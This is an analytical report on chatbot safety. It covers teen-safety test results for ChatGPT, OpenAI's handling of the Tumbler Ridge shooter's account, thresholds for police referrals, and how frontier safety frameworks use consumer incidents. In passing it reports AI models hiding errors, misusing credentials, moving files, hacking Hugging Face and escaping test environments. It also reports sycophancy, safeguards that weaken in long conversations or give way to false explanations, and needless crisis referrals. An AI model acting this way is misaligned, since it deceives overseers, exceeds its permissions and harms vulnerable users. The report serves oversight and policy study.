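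The exact figures depend heavily on the automated judge. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they didn't check how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations. OpenAI made both the judge and GPT-5.5, which could have biased the scores in GPT-5.5's favour. The simulated users may also have behaved differently from real people in crisis. These weaknesses make the order near the bottom of the table uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the large difference between Character.AI and Claude.

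Character.AI's results also show the limits of restricting a product by age. The company bans open-ended chat only for minors, and most of the simulated users were adults.

### Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings and extra features for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them sent before the launch, and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it keeps editorial independence.

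Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply:

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
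| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. In those 26% of replies, it offered no hotline, professional or medical resource, although most replies did encourage the teenager to talk to an adult. The share of replies offering a resource fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is more convincing, especially for depression, where the rate dropped from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource in both periods, below the institute's 95% standard.

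Other results were better. ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused sexual role-play. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR that answers in crisis situations were generally shorter and better in substance (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

Testing before and after the launch also revealed changes that a single test would have missed. Before the launch, virtually all replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was safe, but afterwards only 13% did. The replies became about half as long, but their reading level rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD where the experts thought none was needed. One unnecessary phone number does little harm, but teenagers who see them constantly may learn to ignore them.

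The teen settings may not have caused all of this, because OpenAI also updated the underlying GPT-5.6 models in August. OpenAI needs to know which change was responsible before it can choose a fix. The institute also did not measure how often its graders agreed, so small differences in its more subjective ratings deserve little weight.

OpenAI disputed the findings. A spokesperson said the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The company said its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period studied. The findings and OpenAI's data could both be correct, since more teenagers may have raised subjects that trigger a hotline while ChatGPT became less likely to offer one in any given reply. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing what share of the conversations that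 warranted a hotline included one, before and after the launch.

The two sides also disagree about when ChatGPT should move an account to its teen version. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, told ChatGPT they were 13, and ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never moved the accounts. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals rather than a stated age, and that it can take up to two weeks to decide, with some weaker protections in the meantime. Because the test lasted seven days, it can't show that the system would have failed after two weeks. But a 13-year-old in crisis may not be able to wait that long. OpenAI could apply the full teen protections as soon as a user claims to be a child, then remove them if other evidence shows the user is an adult.

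## Deciding when a flagged conversation goes to a person or the police

Tests and release rules protect only people who will use the next model. When someone describes a harmful plan to the current model, the lab needs a procedure for sending the conversation to an employee who can act on it. The best-documented failure of such a procedure is OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account.

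### What OpenAI did with the account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old took two guns from her home in Tumbler Ridge and killed her mother and 11-year-old brother, according to The New York Times (2026). She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Within two weeks, OpenAI confirmed that in June 2025 it had banned an account linked to her and that its staff had considered telling the police (CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026)).

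The fullest official description of the case is a 26 February letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the shooter's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it, and the company found it only after her name became public.

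In this version of events, the failure was the decision not to refer her, along with what followed. The ban achieved little because it closed only one account, and OpenAI then lost track of someone it had just removed over signs of violence.

### What the lawsuits allege

The Wall Street Journal first reported the internal debate. In its account, relayed by The Standard, some employees thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs allege that the company's investigations team as a whole found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege, on information and belief, that global affairs chief Chris Lehane or someone under him overruled the team, and that Sam Altman ratified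 the decision.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved and denied that public relations played any part. He said the investigators report to him. NPR quoted no denial that staff had recommended a referral. British Columbia makes a similar allegation about overruled staff, but its source is the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal (Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026)), so it doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's story.

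The litigation has grown quickly:

- On 9 March, a wounded girl's family sued in British Columbia's Supreme Court, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).
- In April, seven victims' families sued in California.
- On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own suits. The province's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).
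- On 21 September, the province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco.

The province wants OpenAI to pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general has said that OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province may now obtain it through discovery.

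British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It could have, but only if the police had taken the threat seriously and done something whose effect lasted until the attack in February, nearly eight months after the ban. Lee, a lawyer writing about the case, calls failure to warn a real but difficult legal theory. Still, a call can be worth making even if it would probably change nothing.

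### What has changed since

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria. A user may now qualify for referral without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She also made several promises, which OpenAI has kept to varying degrees:

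| Promise in February 2026 | What OpenAI has disclosed since |
|---|---|
| Keep strengthening the referral criteria | Repeated the looser criteria in April; reported more than 200 referrals for July to September |
| Set up a direct contact with Canadian police | Did not mention one in its April account of the process |
| Get better at catching banned users who return | Says it bans a user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones, but gives no success rate |
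| Periodically reassess the classifiers' thresholds for violence | Says it keeps improving detection, but gives no dates or results |
| Be transparent about referrals | Published one quarterly total; promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 |

The April account is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), and the figure of 200 comes from a post of 30 October. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier figure and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has about a billion weekly users, so 200 referrals is roughly one for every five million users. Referrals are therefore rare, but this rate does not show whether OpenAI is making too few.

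The October post also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*). If users can open another account, they can get around a pause just as they can a ban.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its referral criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. If the looser criteria were also in force by then, OpenAI apparently had not applied them to accounts it had recently decided not to refer. Whenever a lab lowers its referral threshold, it should review the cases that fell just short of the old one. This should take little work, because there shouldn't be many such cases and staff have already read them.

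### Therapists and the duty to warn

Therapists have faced this problem for decades. In 1969, a patient at a University of California clinic told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they might need to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step.

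California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Even this rule doesn't require the patient to name a weapon or a date. OpenAI's criteria in June 2025 seem to have been stricter about such details than the law for therapists.

But the comparison has limits. A therapist has met the patient, can ask a follow-up question and can arrange hospital care. A reviewer at a lab has only text, and may not know whether the writer is planning a crime or writing fiction. The lab also has about a billion users, so even a tiny rate of misjudgment would send police to many innocent people's homes.

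The "should know" part of the *Tarasoff* rule is worth copying, because a lab liable only for threats its employees had actually read could most easily avoid liability by having them read less. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities, which leaves each company to set its own rule. British Columbia has asked for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

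Some evidence also suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced such laws at different times and estimated, in a 2014 paper, that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Patients might have avoided treatment or said less, and therapists might have avoided dangerous patients. A single study like this isn't conclusive, because states that adopted the laws may have differed in other ways. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a lower threshold always saves lives.

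### Who reads the conversations, and how quickly

Under the procedure OpenAI described in April, trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, act against the account or escalate it. A small number of cases then get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, with outside experts for the hardest ones. The design is sensible, but OpenAI has not published how many people do the work or how long each stage takes.

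Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

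A rough calculation shows why staffing matters. Suppose that reviewers read one conversation from a tenth of the roughly 1.35 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and spend ten minutes on each:

135,000 × 10 minutes = 22,500 hours a week

At 30 hours of reading per person, that would take 750 reviewers, before counting false alarms or threats to other people. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that many, but a tiny team, even a highly skilled one, could not do this work. Someone therefore has to choose which conversations will go unread, and that choice should be explicit.

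Reviewers should take flagged conversations in order of urgency, not arrival. If a user says they will act tonight, someone who reads their language should review the conversation within minutes, at any hour. A slowly worsening obsession can wait until the next day. The lab should set a time limit for each level of urgency and track the slowest reviews as well as the average. If reviewers regularly miss the limit, the lab needs more of them or an automatic step in the meantime, such as switching the chat to a safer model.

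### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI's representatives have described the old rule inconsistently. The Standard quoted the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan", while O'Leary wrote of planning that was "credible and imminent". The difference could decide a case, because a credible threat with no date would pass only the first test.

The April version still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Yet the Tumbler Ridge attack came almost eight months after the ban, and OpenAI says it would now refer that account. The conversations may have looked more urgent in June than the delay suggests. If they didn't, OpenAI must be reading "imminent" loosely, and a reviewer who read it literally could again decide not to refer such an account.

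It would be clearer to ask reviewers separately how serious the possible harm is, how believable the intent is, whether the person seems to have the means, and how soon they might act. A believable plan to kill many people should then qualify for referral even without a date, while a vague threat to punch a colleague tomorrow should not. The lab should write up a few dozen anonymised cases, including the Tumbler Ridge account, and check that different reviewers reach the same answers.

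Anthropic has disclosed less. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, reports that the company made two police referrals within six weeks and published no threshold for either. One concerned an alleged threat to Anthropic's own chief executive. The decision to report it was presumably easy, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would respond the same way to a threat against a stranger.

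### Whom to tell

The police are one of several possible recipients, and often the wrong one.

| Recipient | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Almost always, beginning with a direct question and local sources of help | Someone planning violence may switch to another account or service |
| A parent | A minor is in acute distress or fixated on violence | The child may be afraid of that parent |
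| A trusted contact | An adult chose one in advance | The most isolated users may have nobody to name |
| Emergency services | A life is in danger within hours and the lab knows where the person is | Officers may frighten or injure someone in crisis |
| Police | There is a believable threat to other people | An innocent person may be arrested over fiction or an angry remark |

OpenAI's parental alerts work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Parents can't read the conversations, but they are notified when the system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, and are told only what they need to keep the child safe. Since July 2026, they are also alerted if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was reportedly 17 when she used the first account, but OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that September. A parent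 can talk to a child and lock up guns, which a company can't do. But outside testers have found that alerts can fail to arrive, so a lab shouldn't close a case just because it has sent one.

OpenAI has added a feature for adults called Trusted Contact. Web Sage Education's *When the Chat Window Watches Back*, from a little-known site critical of the feature, describes how it works. The user names a friend or relative. If software detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reads the conversation. If the team judges it serious, they send the contact a short message that doesn't reveal what the user wrote. Because the user agreed in advance, this message is much easier to defend than an unexpected call to a relative.

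An adult in suicidal crisis who has named nobody to contact is harder to help. In its April account, OpenAI describes referring users to the police only for harm to others, and says that ChatGPT directs people to emergency help in the most serious cases. Keeping the police out of most suicidal crises is reasonable. A better intermediate step might be for ChatGPT to offer to connect the user to a crisis counsellor immediately, with a summary the user has approved, because some people who won't dial a number may agree to be connected.

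### Privacy, wrongful visits and people who stop confiding

An article in UnHerd (2026) points out that people use chatbots to try out ideas, fantasies and confessions, "thinking out loud inside someone else's platform". Altman has argued that conversations with AI should be as private as those with a therapist, and complained that they lack legal privilege (Dazed). On this view, having software scan every message and employees read some of them is surveillance, even if the purpose is kind.

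The therapist comparison doesn't fully support the objection, since therapists' confidentiality has an exception for serious danger. But therapists usually explain the exception at the start. A lab could do the same with a short notice in the product that says who may read a conversation and what could lead to a referral. It should also stop the chatbot from making up its own version of the rule, as ChatGPT allegedly did with the 26-year-old who later died. The lab should use what reviewers read only for safety, because people will reasonably object if what they write at their worst moments is also used to sell advertising.

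Wrongful police visits are a more concrete danger. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson. This fair concern is a strong reason to require a second reviewer before most referrals, but it hardly justifies staying silent about a suspected mass shooting.

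One case that OpenAI cites as a success shows how hard these decisions are. Rijo recounts press reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or put an innocent man in custody for nearly two months, and a court may eventually establish which. A lab that refers someone should send enough of the exchange for investigators to tell whether the chatbot suggested the idea or the user had asked for a story. It should also warn them that someone else may have been using the account.

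If people learn that a chatbot can report them, those who most need to talk may stop. Nobody seems to have measured this for chatbots, but Edwards's estimate is reason enough to take the risk seriously. A lab could check whether users disclose violent or suicidal thoughts less often after it publicises a new rule, and survey them about what they hold back. The risk is probably greatest for suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than plans to kill others, so the threshold for involving the police should be much higher for suicidal thoughts. When a user has a believable plan to kill other people, protecting the lives at stake matters more than the possibility that some users will confide less.

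### What record to keep

The dispute about Lehane would be easy to resolve if OpenAI had a good record of the decision and released it. For each escalated case, a lab should write down:

- when the classifier flagged the conversation and when a person first read it
- which version of the criteria applied
- what each reviewer recommended, and why
- who made the final decision, with a written reason if it went against the reviewers
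- whom the lab told, what it sent them, and what it later learned about the outcome.

The lab should keep the same record for cases it decided not to refer, because Tumbler Ridge was one of them. A senior person outside the communications and policy teams should read a sample every month. Reviewers should be able to appeal when a manager overrules them on a threat to life, and get an answer within hours.

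Some of this can be public without identifying anyone. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearing house that collects them. The company could also publish the number of its own referrals to police, by country and type of threat, along with the number of cases it escalated but did not refer and the number of referrals in which police found no danger. Without those last two figures, outsiders can't tell whether a rise in referrals means the company is catching more threats or sending police to more innocent people.

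## Carrying the lessons into frontier safety frameworks

After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI changed its rules for referring violent users to the police. Its frontier safety framework, a separate document, governs what the company must do about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Both sets of rules rely on classifiers to detect dangerous users, reviewers to judge the danger and executives to act on it, so a failure under one is a reason to check the other. The labs' published frameworks rarely require that check.

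### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the building of better AI. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in any area until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards during development as well.

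In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The other main texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The version of Anthropic's policy used here took effect on 8 July. Google published its framework in April, and Meta introduced its own the same month in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

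| Framework | Risks tracked | Severity | Use of evidence from released products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A near-critical cyber result and a hacking incident prompted a rewrite in 2026 |
| OpenAI, Governance | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | User feedback, regulators or the press can start an incident investigation |
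| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems | More capable models trigger extra analyses; incidents do not |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Severe harm, at large scale in the case of manipulation | Google aims to learn from incidents within these domains |
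| Meta | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Catastrophic, large-scale outcomes | Reported incidents inform reviews, and a major one prompts an updated report |

xAI, which makes Grok, published a framework in August 2025 that covered malicious use and loss of control. It focused on weapons and cyberattacks that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI may have changed those terms since. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. Grok also did badly in the simulated suicidal crises that Liao and colleagues ran, while Anthropic came first in both comparisons. Weak safety management could explain both of xAI's results, but two companies are far too few to show that good frameworks go with safe chatbots.

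No single chatbot death comes close to these severity thresholds. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, while OpenAI's legal document uses 50 deaths from "a single incident" as its example of severe harm. The "single incident" wording may matter more than the number. A 1% rise in suicides among ChatGPT's users would mean about 810 extra deaths a year, but they would occur on different days in different countries, so a lab that applied the definition to each incident separately would never count them together.

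Evidence from consumer products can enter some of these processes. Under OpenAI's plan for responding to AI safety incidents, staff can open an incident after a user complaint or a press report. They then look for the root cause and may write a retrospective "if needed". A newspaper story about a teenager's suicide could start that process, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether Adam Raine's death or Tumbler Ridge did.

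Other frameworks' triggers for reassessment mostly concern capability. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Google reassesses a new version of a model if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety. Neither rule would require further review if a model became much more sycophantic without becoming more capable, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

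Meta's wording is more open. Its reviewers consider reported incidents involving "other relevant models" as well as the one they are assessing, but they do so to estimate the risk of a catastrophe in one of Meta's three areas. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that a reported suicide had no bearing on that risk.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, once tracked persuasion, a risk much closer to the chatbot cases. It set the critical threshold at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o rated the model "low" in the other three categories and "medium" for persuasion, which was not high enough to stop the release.

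In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

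Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that this did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He also asked OpenAI's o3, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. That answer carries little weight, but Mowshowitz's own point is sound, because a company can't leave a risk to society if society has no access to the model before its release.

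OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o nine days after it dropped the persuasion category from its safety framework, but the old persuasion tests would probably have missed the problem. When OpenAI ran them on GPT-4o, it measured how far AI-written articles and chatbots moved people's political opinions towards a position the testers had chosen. A sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in whatever direction they are already going. Keeping the category would have helped only if OpenAI had broadened it to include this effect.

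Google, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, which it defined as the misuse of a model's manipulative abilities to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that measure both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign the participants to a group without AI or to one of two groups that use a model. They explicitly steer the model in only one of the two. Afterwards they measure attitudes and behaviour again.

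This is probably the closest any of the frameworks comes to testing how a chatbot affects its user's beliefs. A lab could fairly easily adapt the design to test for sycophancy by letting participants choose the topic and running the study for several weeks.

Google's category still leaves out most of the reported cases, because Google defines misuse as a "threat actor" using a model to cause harm. When ChatGPT allegedly encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions, nobody was using it against him. Google also treats manipulation less thoroughly than weapons. In April 2026 it introduced lower "tracked" levels to catch significant risks before they become severe (update to Google DeepMind, 2025), but set none for manipulation.

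OpenAI brought manipulation back in its May 2026 document, probably because the European code that the document is meant to satisfy lists manipulation as a risk. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for a covert political campaign, which may be visible only across many accounts. The argument is much less convincing for sycophancy, since OpenAI concluded in its own review of the April 2025 update that it should have tested for sycophancy before release.

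Anthropic has no manipulation threshold. Its policy mentions the manipulation of users among the tendencies that a developer should rule out in models with access to sensitive systems. The worry there is that a model might sabotage safety work and make a later catastrophe more likely.

### Where the mental health tests sit

OpenAI reports its tests for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance in system cards, alongside other standard tests for disallowed content and separately from its Preparedness ratings. Anthropic leaves non-catastrophic harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google and Meta also refer to wider company practices that cover other risks.

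So labs do have rules and staff for these harms, but neither has the same power to stop a release as a frontier safety framework. OpenAI's framework blocks a model that reaches a High threshold without adequate safeguards, but the company released GPT-5.1 after failures on its mental health test doubled. Moving the test into another document would achieve nothing unless the lab also set a passing score that managers had to respect.

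OpenAI's recent changes have strengthened the part of its framework that covers catastrophic risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared a critical cyber threshold. One of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. By November, OpenAI was still rating new models in the same three categories, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

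In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to score well on a reward. OpenAI's guidelines cover investigating misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

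By OpenAI's own criteria, sycophancy belongs in such a document because it was an unintended result of training. A training safety case could list each reward signal, identify undesirable behaviour that might also score well on it, and name the test that would detect that behaviour. OpenAI would then have had to consider, before April 2025, what besides a good answer earns a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. EconoTimes attributes the changes to the Hugging Face breach and a research model that gained limited internet access. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines alerts from employees' use, and outside parties test its most capable models. EconoTimes doesn't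 mention consumer incidents as an input to any of the reviews. A short news story could have left them out, but OpenAI's headings for the release stage, "misuse and misalignment", also suggest that they aren't an input.

OpenAI has also created a process for employees to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six incidents it disclosed at the same time involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online, according to *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but it isn't clear whether staff can also use the process to report a model that affirms a user's delusions.

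In a questionnaire published with the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer that appears to be OpenAI answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. That answer could describe almost any practice. The company could tell readers more by naming one severe-risk test it changed because of a consumer incident.

### Reasons to expect the lessons to transfer

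Labs use the same models to comfort grieving people and to answer questions about viruses, and training shapes the models' behaviour in both kinds of conversation. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, models gave way under sustained pressure on both medical advice and weapons, which is direct evidence that the two kinds of conversation share at least one weakness.

The argument is weaker for finished products, because labs usually add separate classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic commits to keeping such "classifier guards". A classifier that scores each reply separately should be less affected by a long and friendly conversation than the model is. But if it processes only one message at a time, it may miss a dangerous request that the user has split into many harmless ones. A lab can test whether the model and the classifier fail together.

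Sycophancy also matters because training produced this harmful tendency unintentionally, users liked it, and release tests missed it. People who worry about misaligned AI have long predicted this sort of failure. The case shows that a lab's checks can miss an unintended trait, but it does not mean that a sycophantic model has hidden goals or would resist shutdown. It also gives almost no information about how dangerous the next unintended trait will be.

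Sycophancy can also lead to severe risk more directly. Anthropic expects that AI systems may come to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and warns that these systems might manipulate the evidence. Even a model that wasn't deceptive could make an assessment too optimistic if it tended to agree with a researcher who hoped a safeguard was adequate. A lab that uses models this way should test them for sycophancy towards its own staff.

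Consumer incidents can also show how a company handles safety concerns, including whether managers listen to uneasy testers, how long a warning takes to reach someone with authority, and what happens when safety conflicts with a launch. The same leaders often make the final decisions about both consumer products and frontier safety. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the Preparedness Framework, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on a risk report.

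Decisions about weapons may still get more care, since everyone involved knows the stakes. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which is evidence that commercial pressure does not always override those standards. But the Raine family's complaint quotes OpenAI's preparedness team calling the GPT-4o testing process "squeezed". If the quotation is fair, it is direct evidence that release pressure has already affected the tests for catastrophic risks.

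The last argument is that catastrophes are too rare to learn from. No lab can measure how well it stops biological attacks by counting them. But OpenAI's systems presumably handle thousands of conversations about self-harm every day, enough to measure how often a flag leads to a decision and how long that takes.

This argument is weaker than it was two years ago because labs now have severe-risk incidents of their own. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that AI agents had escaped from testing environments at least 80 times. Labs can learn about containing models from such incidents, but not much about detecting one dangerous person among a billion users or keeping that person out after a ban. The consumer record is most useful for those two problems.

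### Reasons to keep them apart

People who want to build a biological weapon know what they are asking for and may have money, training and patience. A chatbot should firmly refuse them, and the lab should probably ban them. But a person in a suicidal crisis is usually not trying to defeat the safeguards. A longer conversation may help them, and ending the conversation could harm them.

This is a good argument against copying the fixes, but a weaker one against sharing what the lab learned about detection, because some of the failures are very similar. Luca Cella Walker got past ChatGPT's safeguard with a false explanation, which is also one of the simplest things an attacker could try. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was a danger to other people and came back after a ban.

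Frequent small harms and rare vast ones also need different statistics. A lab that halves its failure rate with suicidal users does a lot of good, but halving the rate for biological weapons might still leave a single failure that kills millions. If an attack that kills 8 million people has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 800 deaths a year, about as many as a 1% rise in suicides among ChatGPT's users would add. Both figures are invented, and the comparison shows only that a lab can't dismiss either risk on size alone.

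Progress on frequent harms can mislead a company about rarer, more severe ones. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. A lab could make the same mistake if it treated better mental health scores as evidence about weapons risks. However, the panel also found weak safety leadership and slow follow-up on known hazards, which could plausibly contribute to many kinds of accident. Although the rate of one harm is a poor guide to the risk of another, the way managers respond to warnings about one may be good evidence of how they would handle others.

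Labs also worry about diluting attention. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and not grow to address "every obligation we face". This concern is reasonable. A safety group that reviewed every troubling conversation would have little time for the rare decision that could affect millions of people, and its members might start treating alarms as routine.

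The worry applies mainly to adding new risk categories. A lab can keep its list of catastrophic risks unchanged and still check whether an incident has undermined something the list depends on. This might require reading only a few pages before each major release.

Separate teams probably do each job better, too. Psychiatrists know how to respond to mania, and microbiologists know which laboratory steps are hard. But separation leaves gaps unless someone is responsible for the risks that no team covers. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it relied partly on its misuse investigators, who were not yet looking for users in psychological distress. It also had no release test for sycophancy, so each team could have done its own job well and still missed the problem.

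On balance, labs should keep consumer harms out of their catastrophic risk tiers and set separate release rules for those harms. They should also require the people who run the frontier safety framework to consider what consumer incidents reveal about shared safeguards.

### What to transfer

| Incident finding | Assumption it bears on | Suggested change | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards weaken in long conversations | A model that refuses a short request for weapons help will keep refusing | Run severe-risk tests over long conversations, on the finished product with memory switched on | Strong for models, untested for whole products |
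| Flags lead to no action | Monitoring after release reduces risk | Measure the time from flag to decision, and the share of flags that nobody reads | Strong |
| A banned user returns | Banning an account stops the person | Have testers try to return after a ban, and publish the share caught | Strong |
| A false explanation gets past a safeguard | A stated professional purpose is a reason to relax restrictions | Verify who the user is before granting exemptions | Strong for unverified claims |
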